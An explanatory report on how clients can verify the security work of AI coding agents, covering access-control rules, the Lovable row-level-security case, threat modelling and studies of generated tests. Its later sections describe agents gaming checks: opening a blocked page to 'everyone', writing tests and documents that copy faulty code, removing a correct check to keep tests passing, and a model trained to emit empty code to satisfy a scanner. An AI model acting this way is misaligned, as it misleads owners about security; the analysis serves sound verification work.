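If the agent adds a page that exports invoices without giving it a rule, nobody can open the page. A simple script can also find the omission by comparing the application's pages with the entries in `RULES`. The script won't wrongly flag the product page, because the word `everyone` records that the page is open on purpose.

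The script checks that each page has a rule, but not that the rule is right. The entry `"show_invoice": logged_in` would pass and bring back defect (c), and an agent could get a blocked page working by declaring it open to `everyone`. The check also works only if every request goes through it. If the marketplace keeps PDF copies of its invoices in cloud storage at public addresses, customers can fetch them without going through the application. OWASP also advises developers to configure the refusal explicitly, because a framework's default may change in a later version.

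### Comparing two requests

Metamorphic testing can find some authorization flaws without a written policy. A tester who doesn't know the right output for any single input may still know how two outputs should be related. For example, the shortest route from A to B on an undirected map should be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program gives two different lengths, the tester can tell it is wrong without knowing the correct length.

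Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, apply this idea to access control:

1. A crawler logs in as several users and records which addresses the site's pages offer to each of them.
2. The tool picks an address that the site offers to one user but not to another.
3. It requests that address as the second user.
4. If both users get the same response, it reports a vulnerability.

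At the marketplace, one buyer's order list links to invoice 17 and another buyer's doesn't. The second buyer requests the invoice anyway and gets the same page as the first, so the tool reports defect (c).

*Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the same project, defined 22 relations, which automated 16 of the 90 activities in OWASP's testing guide. The 2022 catalogue has 76 relations, which automate 39 percent of the OWASP activities that other tools don't. They can also detect about 45 percent of the 223 CWE weaknesses that MITRE attributes to violations of security design principles. On Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, and Joomla, a system for managing websites, the tool found 85 percent of the targeted vulnerabilities, as well as a new one in Jenkins. At most 0.19 percent of the generated requests led to a false alarm, though a tool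 that sends thousands of requests overnight could still produce a fair number of false alarms.

The method treats what the site offers a user as the policy. If the support desk's pages link to every invoice, the tool won't report a problem when a clerk opens one, so it misses (e). Some relations also need a little policy from the tester, such as who supervises whom, because a supervisor may legitimately see a subordinate's pages. Others include a policy decision that owners might dispute. In one, the tool moves the clock forward by about a year and reports a fault if the site doesn't demand a new password, which would be a false alarm for an owner who doesn't want passwords to expire.

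A tester could also write a relation for defect (d), for example that adding an item to a basket never lowers the total. Adding minus three lamps would violate this relation, but so might a discount for buying three.

### Row-level security and the Lovable case

Databases can enforce access rules too. With row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database, a rule attached to a table determines which rows each user may read or change. A scanner can easily confirm that the invoice table has such a rule. This one would satisfy it:

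```sql
CREATE POLICY "Read invoices" ON invoices
FOR SELECT TO anon USING (true);
```

The `anon` role stands for visitors who have not logged in, and the condition `true` holds for every row. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, warns in its *Row Level Security* documentation that a rule like this opens every row the role can reach and should apply only to public data.

Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, relied heavily on these rules. Its applications sent requests from the visitor's browser straight to the database, using a key that anyone could see, so row-level security was almost the only protection for the data. In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low, who worked at the rival company Replit, tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. Their script recorded the database requests that each homepage made and changed them to fetch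 all the data. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that the script found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 projects, about 10 percent of those tested. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script never logged in or went beyond the homepages, so it may have missed more. But Palmer doesn't explain how he excluded data that the owners meant to publish.

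In April, Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether the rule was correct or suited the application. Even this check could have helped, because many of these projects had no rule. It would not have been enough for Linkable, a Lovable-built site that Palmer tested again on 24 May. Row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the part of the request that identified the user, he could read everything and insert a record marked as paid. Palmer was testing from outside and couldn't see the rules, though the result is consistent with rules that existed but let strangers through.

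Lovable disputes the vulnerability record. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical at 9.3 out of 10 and notes the company's position that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. Lovable is partly right, because only the customer knows which data should be public, but a customer who describes a website in plain language may never have heard of row-level security.

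Scanners can do better than check for existence. Neon's *Data API Advisors*, from another database company, describes an automatic check that warns about rules that are always true. The marketplace's invoice table shows how far this gets:

| Rule on the invoice table | Does a rule exist? | Is it always true? | Does it match the owner's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with row-level security switched on | No | – | No, nobody can read an invoice |
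| Everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any logged-in user | Yes | No | No, this is defect (c) |
| The buyer only | Yes | No | No, it shuts out sellers and the support desk |
| The buyer, the seller, or support with an open ticket | Yes | No | Yes |

The third and fourth rules pass both automatic checks, so a checker needs the matrix to reject them. The requests derived from the matrix would also detect a subtler mistake, adding the correct rule but leaving the old one in place. PostgreSQL combines ordinary rules with "or", so a row is visible if any of them allows it, and the correct rule has no effect beside one that admits everyone. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), the technical advisory on the case, recommends much the same test, logging in as one user and trying to read another's data.

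### Which structural rules a program can check

The database's settings also reveal defect (f), the account that all services share. PostgreSQL can list each account's rights, so the owner's developers could write down which rights each service needs and have a script compare the two lists.

| Service | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Products | Nothing |
| Invoices | Orders, invoices, tickets | Invoices |
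| Refunds | Orders, invoices, refunds | Refunds |

The script reports any right that isn't in the table and any account that two services share. It will catch (f), as well as an agent that later gives the search service access to invoices to make a feature easier to build.

Other structural rules restrict which parts of a program may use which others. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a tool that reads an agent's instruction file and generates checks from it. For a rule such as "the search code must not call the invoice code", the tool can represent the program as a graph of its parts and look for a forbidden connection. It leaves architectural rules that depend on meaning to a language model. "Keep business logic out of the page templates" would be such a rule, since two competent developers might disagree about whether calculating a discount is business logic.

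People have to make some structural decisions before there is a rule for a script to check. Row-level security shows or hides whole rows, so Palmer recommends separate tables for sensitive and harmless data. A script can enforce that separation once someone has labelled the columns, but a person has to decide whether a seller's phone number is sensitive. A person also has to decide whether a small shop needs three separate services.

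### From prose to executable rules

Few owners will write Cedar rules themselves, but several tools from 2026 translate ordinary sentences into rules that a machine can enforce.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates written access rules into Rego, another policy language. The tool finds the sentences that state a rule, extracts their parts, writes the policy, and generates and runs tests. Of the policies the tool accepted, 95.3 percent compiled. They passed 82.2 percent of the positive tests and 98.9 percent of the negative ones. If positive tests are requests the policy should allow, most of the errors lock out people who should have access, which is safer than letting in people who should not. But the tool writes both the policy and the tests, so if it misreads a sentence, it could produce a wrong rule and a matching wrong test.

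*AutoCedar* (2026) separates defining what counts as correct from writing the rules. The tool first derives a formal target from reviewed material and links each part of the target to the sentence it came from. A language model then writes Cedar rules. Whenever the rules don't meet the target, the tool returns the failure to the model, with an example request if there is one, and the model tries again. The target stays fixed, so the model can't succeed by changing it.

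| Test | AutoCedar | Same model, writing the rules directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rules equivalent to a reference policy (200 cases) | 89.0% | 66.0% |
| Requests that the policy's vocabulary could express | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Of those, requests decided correctly | 99.3% | 43.1% |

On a separate set of 221 tasks that came with a formal target, AutoCedar met the target every time. When it had to derive the target from written material, its rules differed from the reference policy in 11 percent of cases. The model can evidently write rules to a precise target, so most of the remaining errors probably come from misinterpreting the text. The second row of the table shows a related problem, which is that about one request in seven depended on something the policy could not express, just as the marketplace's rules couldn't mention tickets if nobody had included tickets in the data.

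Evidence from bug fixing, not authorization, also suggests that instructions work better when a program enforces them. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) found that giving agents a bug-fixing method as written instructions brought no improvement over a bare prompt. When a program made the agents follow the same steps and checked the results, they solved 14 to 22 percentage points more tasks. The gain disappeared with models that were too weak to do the work.

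### Restricting what the agent can write

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will check formal rules carefully enough for this to be safe. He discusses Astrogator, which has the user confirm a formal statement of what the program should do and then compares the code with it. In a test with 1,260 programs, it verified 83 percent of the correct ones and recognised 92 percent of the incorrect ones. Developers still have to confirm the statement and deal with the uncertain cases, and Livshits points out that many people who code with AI accept every change.

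He is also sceptical about using AI to attack or review the finished code. Serious flaws often lie on rare paths through a program, so a reviewer that finds nothing may not have reached them, and an attacker with a better model might find them.

Livshits would rather prevent the model from producing insecure code. Most language models write a program from beginning to end, so if a half-written program hasn't yet made a visitor's text safe, nobody can tell whether the rest will. Diffusion models, which work on the whole program at once, would let a tool apply fixed constraints to complete functions or modules. Livshits argues that this is practical because most security fixes are a line or two long and stay within one function.

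The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its examples are pattern-level weaknesses, such as a missing check on the length of a list or text that a page displays without sanitizing it. For these, one fixed constraint could serve nearly every application. A constraint could also guarantee that all code calls `may_read_invoice` before reading an invoice, but somebody would still have to get the ticket rule from the owner and write it into that function.

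### What the owner still has to confirm

The owner can notice a mistake without reading Cedar or Rego, because the nine requests are in plain language. An owner can say, for example, whether a clerk should see an invoice whose ticket closed yesterday. Cedar's comparisons can produce more questions like this, such as the one about the clerk who bought a lamp. Confirming the policy is therefore easier than you would expect from Livshits' argument, at least for a small application whose owner is willing to spend an hour on it.

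A program can also look for some gaps in the policy. The matrix covers only reading, so a script that lists the application's functions would show that nobody has decided who may correct or delete an invoice. Until the owner decides, an application that denies by default will refuse both actions. The script can find missing entries only for functions that exist and roles that someone has defined.

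A rule that is complete and precise but not quite what the owner meant is harder to find. "While a ticket on it is open" might mean that any clerk may read the invoice, or only the clerk handling the ticket. If someone thinks of both readings, Cedar can find a request on which they differ, and the owner can choose between them in a few seconds. If nobody does, all nine tests pass, and every clerk can read a customer's invoice as soon as that customer asks one of them for help.

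## Threat models as a required deliverable, and how far they can be verified

The invoice tests can't reveal an interpretation of the ticket rule that nobody has considered. Threat modelling is the usual way to look for such problems early. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, describe it as a systematic search for security and privacy threats that starts from an abstract description of a system's design. A client could require a coding agent to deliver a threat model with the code, but would then need a way to decide whether to accept it.

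### What a threat model contains

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Analysts usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. These diagrams come in several styles, but all have four kinds of part: external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running code), data stores and data flows (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, *ThreMoLIA*, 2025). Analysts often add trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts with different levels of trust, such as a visitor's browser and the server.

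Many analysts use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to answer the second question. According to *TRACE* (2026), Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it at Microsoft. The table follows the definitions in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015).

| Category | What happens | Parts it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes for another | External entities, processes |
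| Tampering | An attacker changes data or other resources | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | An attacker obtains private information | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | An attacker makes part of the system unavailable | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains access that the system normally protects | Processes |

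The analyst first lists assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the network, because these determine which threats are possible. For each part of the diagram, the analyst then looks for threats in the categories that apply to it and writes down what to do about them.

### A threat model for refunds

The marketplace's owner requires a second person to approve any refund above 500 euros. Suppose the agent delivers the refund function with this diagram, in which the dotted lines are trust boundaries:

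```
clerk    --(1) request-->   :                  :
                            :  refund service  :  --(5) payment-->  payment provider
approver --(2) approval-->  :    |       ^     :
                            :   (4)     (3)    :
                            :    v       |     :
                            :     database     :
```

Flow 3 carries the order details, and flow 4 carries the refund record. The agent lists two assumptions, that every staff member has their own account and that the payment provider carries out each instruction only once. It then lists six threats.

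| Threat | Category and part | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves a refund from a colleague's unlocked computer | Spoofing, approver | Ask the approver for a one-time code | Approve without a code |
| A clerk raises the amount after approval | Tampering, flow 1 | Cancel the approval if the amount changes | Get 600 euros approved, then change it to 900 |
| A clerk denies having entered a refund | Repudiation, clerk | Keep a log that staff can't edit | Enter a refund and try to delete its log entry |
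| A stolen backup reveals buyers' bank details | Information disclosure, database | Encrypt the backups | Open a backup without the key |
| Someone floods the service with requests | Denial of service, refund service | Limit requests per account | Send 1,000 requests in a minute |
| A clerk skips the approval page and sends a request straight to the server | Elevation of privilege, refund service | Check the amount and the approver on the server | Request 501 euros without approval |

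The threat model looks competent, with one threat for each STRIDE category, but it misses the gap in the owner's rule that lets a clerk split a 900-euro refund into two payments of 450.

### Who asks for threat models

The older ASVS had two relevant clauses, which IssueHunt's *OWASP ASVS Self Check* reproduces. Clause 1.1.2 required "threat modeling for every design change or sprint planning" to identify threats, plan countermeasures and guide security testing. Clause 1.1.4 required "documentation and justification of all the application's trust boundaries, components, and significant data flows", which amounts to a data-flow diagram with reasons. In version 5, OWASP dropped the chapter that contained both clauses.

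NIST's Secure Software Development Framework also lists threat modelling as one way to assess a design's risks. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that medical device makers include threat-modelling documents in their premarket applications. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) call threat modelling a widely known technique in a report commissioned by the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, but the report does not oblige anyone to use it.

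Clause 1.1.4 at least produces a document that a checker can compare with the application, but neither ASVS clause lets the checker tell whether the developers missed a threat.

### Six tests for a delivered threat model

A client can ask increasingly difficult questions about the agent's threat model. The table shows who or what can answer each one, and how well the refund example does on it.

| Test | Who or what can decide | Refund threat model |
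|---|---|---|
| It exists | A script | Passes |
| It has the required form | A script | Passes |
| Its diagram matches the code | A program for most differences, a developer for the rest | Fails, because other services also use the database |
| It considers every part and trust boundary | A script can find gaps, but a person must judge the entries | Fails, because it covers 6 of 30 combinations |
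| Each threat leads to a mitigation and a test | A script can check the links and run the tests, but a person must judge whether they fit the threat | Passes |
| Its threats and priorities are the right ones | Someone who knows the business, without a complete list to check against | Fails, because the split refund is missing |

The first two tests are easy to automate. Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to have their tool check the syntax of generated threat models, for example in the Open Threat Model file format. The client's script could also check syntax and reject a model with an empty field.

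A well-formatted threat model is weak evidence of good analysis, even when people grade it. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers graded security reports written by language models. For the top mark on threats, a report needed at least five distinct threats, each with an identifier, a name, a description, a STRIDE category, entry points, assets and a mitigation. GPT-5 mini met all the criteria. The agent's threat model for refunds would come close with a few more columns. Omitting the split-refund threat wouldn't lower its mark, because the scale counts the threats a report lists.

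### Comparing the diagram with the code

A program can draw its own data-flow diagram from the source code and compare it with the agent's. The best-documented example is Code2DFD, a tool for Java applications that consist of several small services. *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (2023) describes how it works:

1. It reads configuration and build files, which name the services and some of the connections between them.
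2. It searches the code for commands with a known meaning, such as the one that starts an authorization server.
3. Where programmers have chosen their own names, it searches twice. It might first look for `BCryptPasswordEncoder`, a standard class for hashing passwords, and find that the programmer named an instance `encoder`. It then looks for `encoder.encode` to find where the hashing takes place.

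The researchers drew diagrams of 17 open-source applications by hand, used seven of them to develop the tool, and tested it on the other ten. Precision is the share of reported items that were correct, and recall is the share of actual items that the tool reported.

| Items in the ten test applications | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Services, external entities and data flows | 0.96 | 0.89 |
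| Security annotations | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Code2DFD found all 70 services but only 152 of the 181 data flows. It drew some flows in the wrong direction, and each of these counted as both a false report and a miss. An analysis took four seconds on average across all 17 applications, so a team could run it after every change.

Security annotations, which are labels such as "encryption" or "authorization server", were harder to find. This was particularly true for authentication and authorization, because developers configure them in many places. The tool also can't automatically recognise security functions that a team has written itself, so it would probably miss the marketplace's own approval check. One label marks pages that check authorization before they run, but it doesn't show whether the check is adequate, so a page with the wrong refund limit would get it too.

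These results come from fairly small applications. The researchers left out one with more than 40 services because drawing its diagram by hand would have taken too long. One researcher drew all the reference diagrams, and three others checked about a tenth of the items. The tool would also need new search rules for the marketplace, which is written in Python.

The comparison could still be useful with such rules. In the delivered marketplace, the search and invoice services use the same database account as the refund service, which is defect (f). A diagram drawn from the code would show all three services connected to the database, but the agent's diagram shows only one. An attacker who broke into the search page could mark a refund as approved, and nobody relying on the agent's diagram would think of this.

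A developer can settle each reported difference by looking at the code, without asking the owner, so the match between diagram and code is largely checkable. But a program that misses one flow in six can't prove that the diagram is complete. An agent can also pass the check easily by drawing its diagram from the finished code, which gives the client an accurate picture of a design that may still be bad.

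### Considering every part

The STRIDE table determines how many combinations of part and category the agent has to consider. For a diagram with *e* external entities, *f* flows, *s* stores and *p* processes, the number is

n = 2e + 3f + 3s + 6p

The refund diagram has one process, five flows, one store and three external entities, so n = 6 + 15 + 3 + 6 = 30. The agent's six threats cover six of these combinations. None of them concerns the payment provider or the instructions it receives, which cross a trust boundary, so nobody has considered whether someone could change the account that receives the money.

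A script can find the 24 missing entries, but it can't check whether anyone has thought about an entry. If the client required all 30, the agent could fill in the missing ones with "not applicable, low risk" within seconds.

Thorough threat modelling takes a long time. Scandariato and colleagues had student teams analyse a newspaper publisher's system. The diagrams had about 14 parts on average, but each combination of part and threat type can lead to several specific threats, so an average diagram had 214 possible threats. The researchers calculate that one analyst would need up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

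Analysts therefore often treat similar parts as one, which means someone has to judge whether the parts are similar. For example, a refund request and an approval both travel from a browser to the server, but a forged approval does more damage.

Even a carefully completed grid can miss the split refund. *TRACE* criticises STRIDE for categories that don't cover who is acting or whether the action was authorised. A clerk who splits a refund into two of 450 euros uses their own account, alters no data in transit and leaves an accurate log. An analyst could file this under elevation of privilege, but only after realising that the owner would object.

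### From threats to tests

A script can confirm that every threat in the model has a mitigation and a test, and that the tests pass. It can also catch a test that does nothing. For example, if someone removes the approval check from a copy of the code, the test that requests 501 euros should fail.

The script can't determine whether a mitigation is good enough. A one-time code stops a clerk from using a colleague's unlocked computer, unless the colleague has also left their phone on the desk. The owner has to decide whether that risk matters at a company with three clerks.

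*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, suggests that a reader could judge a description's usefulness by whether it pinpoints the design flaw, proposes mitigations, argues why the threat matters and fits the particular system. A script that only looks for a mitigation would accept "An attacker may tamper with data, so validate all input", even though that sentence could appear in the threat model of any application.

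### How many threats people miss

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people find threats with STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in 14 teams analysed the publisher's system. In the third year, the system already had authentication and authorization controls.

The researchers used a published catalogue of general threats as their reference. For the first ten teams, two experts decided which of these threats applied, about 60 per team, and compared each team's report with that list.

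| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First two years, ten teams | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Third year, four teams | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Most of the threats the students reported were correct, but the students missed about two thirds of the threats in the catalogue. In the first two years, the best team found 53 of 55 threats, and the weakest found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats.

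The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, since they rated finding threats as neither easy nor hard. The researchers recommend that training warn people about overlooked threats to prevent overconfidence.

Professionals might do better than students, although the students had more training than many practitioners. The researchers cite a report from Microsoft that most practitioners there had no more than two hours of training in threat modelling.

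Scoring against the catalogue may have understated or overstated how well the students did. A reported threat counted as correct only if it clearly matched a catalogue entry, so a team could have lost marks for reporting a threat specific to this publisher, but not for missing one.

### Labelling a threat and finding one

Language models have been tested both on naming the STRIDE categories of a given threat and on finding threats from a description of a system, which are quite different tasks.

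In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could categorize six known threats to 5G mobile networks. Each model had to decide whether each of six categories applied to each threat, which made 36 yes-or-no decisions. The most accurate model got 72 percent right, averaged over four ways of asking.

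This is a poor result, because 22 of the 36 correct answers were "no", and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61 percent.

Some of the models' errors are debatable, though. Every model labelled the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, but the answer key listed only information disclosure because the researchers considered the attack from the phone user's side. They acknowledge that other labels may also be valid. The models showed a clearer weakness in often labelling only an attack's immediate effect. For example, they labelled eavesdropping as information disclosure but rarely added spoofing or tampering, which an attacker could carry out using the intercepted information.

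Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, used the same six threats to test whether specialist training helps. They compared eight small open models, half of them with extra training on telecommunications or security texts, in 52 configurations. Their main measure starts from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and reduces it for unusable answers:

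penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid answers)

When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a general model, scored highest at 68.75 percent. A version of the same model with security training reached 62.86 percent at best. The specialist models did not consistently beat the general ones.

The task was easier than it sounds because several of the descriptions contained the answer. For example, one described a false message as "resulting in the escalation of privileges". All the models were small, so the results provide little evidence about the systems that now write most agent-generated code.

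More importantly for the refund function, someone had already found all six threats. A model could label them perfectly and still miss the split refund. A wrong label does little harm if the developers still choose a good mitigation, but they can't choose one for a threat nobody has found.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested how well threat modeling tools find known vulnerabilities in two deliberately insecure applications, a cloud application with seven vulnerabilities and a banking application with 63. The tools received diagrams and descriptions of each application but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

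| Tool | Cloud application (7) | Bank (63) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, the two results with documentation merged | – | 58 |

ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, used GPT-5. With its best configuration on each application, it covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed the cloud application's "insecure direct object reference", the same kind of flaw as the marketplace's invoice page (c). ThreMoLIA covered that flaw and all nine of the bank's authentication and authorization flaws.

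These results are much better than the students', but the two aren't comparable because the students had to find each kind of threat in a catalogue, whereas ThreMoLIA had to cover a list of flaws. Adamov and colleagues also didn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a long list of vague warnings would have scored well. For example, the warning "Users may reach data that isn't theirs" could cover several of the bank's flaws at once.

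GPT-5's training data may also have included the applications, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which introduces a test of threat modelling for cloud systems, warns that many security tests for language models may fail to distinguish memorisation from understanding.

Language models may find more weaknesses when they start from a structure that a program has extracted from the code. In *ACaM* (2026), researchers planted chains of weaknesses in the code of AI agents and tried to reconstruct them. Combining static analysis with a language model worked better than using either alone. The researchers attribute this to the extracted structure, which turned an open-ended judgement into a bounded one. For the marketplace, this suggests giving the model a diagram drawn from the code instead of asking it what could go wrong with refunds.

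But people had planted the weaknesses in all these tests, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. None of the tests shows whether a model would notice the gap in this owner's 500-euro limit.

### Deciding which threats matter most

A threat model usually ranks its threats so that developers know what to fix first. STRIDE does not include a ranking. Microsoft used to combine it with a scoring scheme called DREAD but, according to *TRACE*, dropped DREAD because the scores were too subjective.

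The ranking can depend on when people consider risk. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two methods in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The latter group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

How much a weakness matters also depends on which attackers the analyst has in mind. *ACaM* assesses its findings once for an outsider who can only send messages and files, and once for an attacker who can already write to the same machine. A weakness that only the second attacker can use might be urgent at a bank and unimportant on a hobbyist's computer.

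At the marketplace, the agent might rank the flood of requests first because such attacks are common online. The owner might worry more about dishonest clerks after losing money to one last year. A checker can confirm that the agent gave reasons for its ranking, but only someone who knows about the clerk can tell that the ranking is wrong.

### Why no list contains every threat

To measure completeness, a checker needs to know how many threats the agent missed:

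recall = found / (found + missed)

But anyone with a complete list of threats to the marketplace would not need the agent to write one. Adamov and colleagues add that the number of valid threats has no theoretical upper limit. An analyst can always make a threat more specific, add another step to an attack or consider a different attacker.

Researchers therefore measure recall against a substitute. Each substitute could leave out the split refund.

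| Reference list | What recall against it measures | When it includes the split refund |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of general threats | How thoroughly the analyst applied the catalogue | Only under a broad heading such as elevation of privilege |
| A threat model written by experts | How far the analyst agrees with the experts | If an expert thought of it |
| The known vulnerabilities of a test application | How many recognised flaws the analyst covered | If someone planted it |

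A client could object that statistics can estimate the number of missing threats without a complete list to check against. If two analysts work separately and find n₁ and n₂ threats, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two analysts find mostly different threats, there are probably many more to find.

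The results for the bank show how this can go wrong. With documentation, ThreMoLIA covered 54 vulnerabilities in one configuration and 52 in the other, and the merged result covered 58. If the merged result contains everything that either covered, 48 vulnerabilities were in both. The estimated total is then

54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

Five of the bank's 63 vulnerabilities were still missing, but a client who saw this would conclude that the tool had found almost everything.

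The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. Two runs of the same model are not independent, and some threats are harder to find than others. A client can use the estimate to spot a clearly incomplete threat model, but an estimate that few threats are missing is much weaker evidence that the threat model is complete.

### Assumptions that a reviewer can dispute

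One could reply that an incomplete threat model can still be worth having. A reviewer can use even a poor one to see what its author believed, and can then dispute it.

The Belgian students provide some support for this. In the third year, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after their STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, they assumed that the system would somehow identify its users, although the assignment had asked them to deal with this. Their authorization rules covered creating and changing articles but not deleting them. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues caution that these observations are preliminary. The teams had also spent many more hours on the system by then, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

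The refund model makes an assumption of this kind, that every member of staff has their own account. The owner might read this and say that the weekend staff share one login. In that case, the server could not verify whether a second person had approved a refund. The owner would have found a serious problem, without any security expertise, in a threat model that fails three of the six tests.

This is a good reason to ask for a threat model, but a weaker reason to treat one as proof of security. The owner has to read it, which is less likely if the agent has filled 30 combinations with text, and can dispute only what the agent has written down. The split refund depends on the agent's unstated assumption that the 500-euro limit applies to each refund separately. An agent that misunderstood a rule when it wrote the code is likely to leave the misunderstanding out of its threat model.

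A client can reduce this problem by asking for a particular kind of assumption. For every number and condition in the owner's policy, the agent would have to state how it had interpreted the rule, and the owner would have to answer yes or no. For refunds, the list might include:

- The limit of 500 euros applies to each refund, not to all refunds on an order.
- The second person may be any member of staff, including another clerk.
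- A refund of exactly 500 euros needs no approval.

A script can check that the agent has listed an interpretation of each rule and that the owner has responded to it. The agent may still overlook an ambiguity, but an owner who reads the first sentence is quite likely to notice that a clerk could pay out 900 euros in two parts.

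## When the same agent writes the rule, the code and the test

The owner can only answer the agent's questions about a rule if they come up before the agent settles them itself. Suppose the agent builds the support desk first. Its code returns any invoice to any user with the support role, which is defect (e). The agent then reads its own code and adds this sentence to the authorization document:

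> Support staff may read any invoice.

The document now satisfies ASVS clause V8.1.1, and the code satisfies V8.2.2 because it does exactly what the document permits. Clerks can still read invoices without an open ticket.

This result was inevitable. When an agent copies the document's access rules from the code, the access the document permits (D) equals the access the program grants (P), so every program passes the check that P ⊆ D.

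The check can't catch slips either. If the agent typed 5,000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, a document copied from the code will also give the limit as 5,000.

Tests can inherit the defect in the same way. An agent that derives its tests from the finished support desk might write:

```python
def test_support_can_read_invoice():
    assert get("/invoices/17", user=clerk_without_ticket).status == 200
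```

If a developer later adds the missing ticket check, this test will fail, and an agent instructed to keep all tests passing might remove the check. The threat model is unlikely to help, because the agent's own document permits a clerk to read an invoice without a ticket. The threat model could still pass every acceptance test that a script can apply.

### A guess, an omission or a target

An agent could arrive at these matching files in three ways, which call for different remedies.

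| What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| *Honest guess:* the owner never mentioned tickets, so the agent chose a rule | The brief contains no ticket rule, and the agent follows the rule once somebody states it |
| *Repeated omission:* the brief contained the ticket rule, but the agent overlooked it in the code and then based the tests and threat model on the code | A fresh session with the brief, but without the code, writes a test that fails |
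| *Optimisation:* training or repeated attempts favoured whatever passes the check | Results improve on the checks that guided the agent but not on others, or the agent loosened the document after a failed check |

The client can't tell from the finished files alone which of these cases occurred. They also need the original brief, the dated history of every file and the results of each check. The agent's working notes may help, but they could leave out the real reason for a choice.

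### Tests that inherit a fault

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how many fewer faults a model's tests detect when the model has seen its own faulty code, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, solved programming tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept only faulty solutions and dropped those whose faults were easy to find. Each model then wrote tests once in the same conversation as the faulty code and once in a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

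Tests written after the code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

Models that received both the description and the code did hardly better than models that received only the code. They still did worse than models that received only the description, even when prompts told them to reason step by step or to verify their tests. Claude Haiku wrote almost twice as many tests when it had to verify them, yet it detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Both sets of tests ran about 97 percent of the program's lines, so a coverage report would not have revealed the problem.

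Part of the reason is that models treat the code's behaviour as the intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw faulty code wrote many more tests that passed on the faulty program and failed on the corrected one. Only 2.98 percent of their tests exposed the fault.

These experiments concern ordinary faults, not access rules, and Konstantinou and colleagues used fairly small models. But an overlooked ticket rule is the same sort of mistake, since the code doesn't do what the brief requires. An agent's tests are therefore likely to miss it often too.

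### Code that satisfies the scanner

A model can be optimised to pass a check without any intent to deceive. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. In early experiments, the reward depended only on whether a program analysis found defects, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which gave the analysis no defects to find.

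The researchers then added unit tests to the reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

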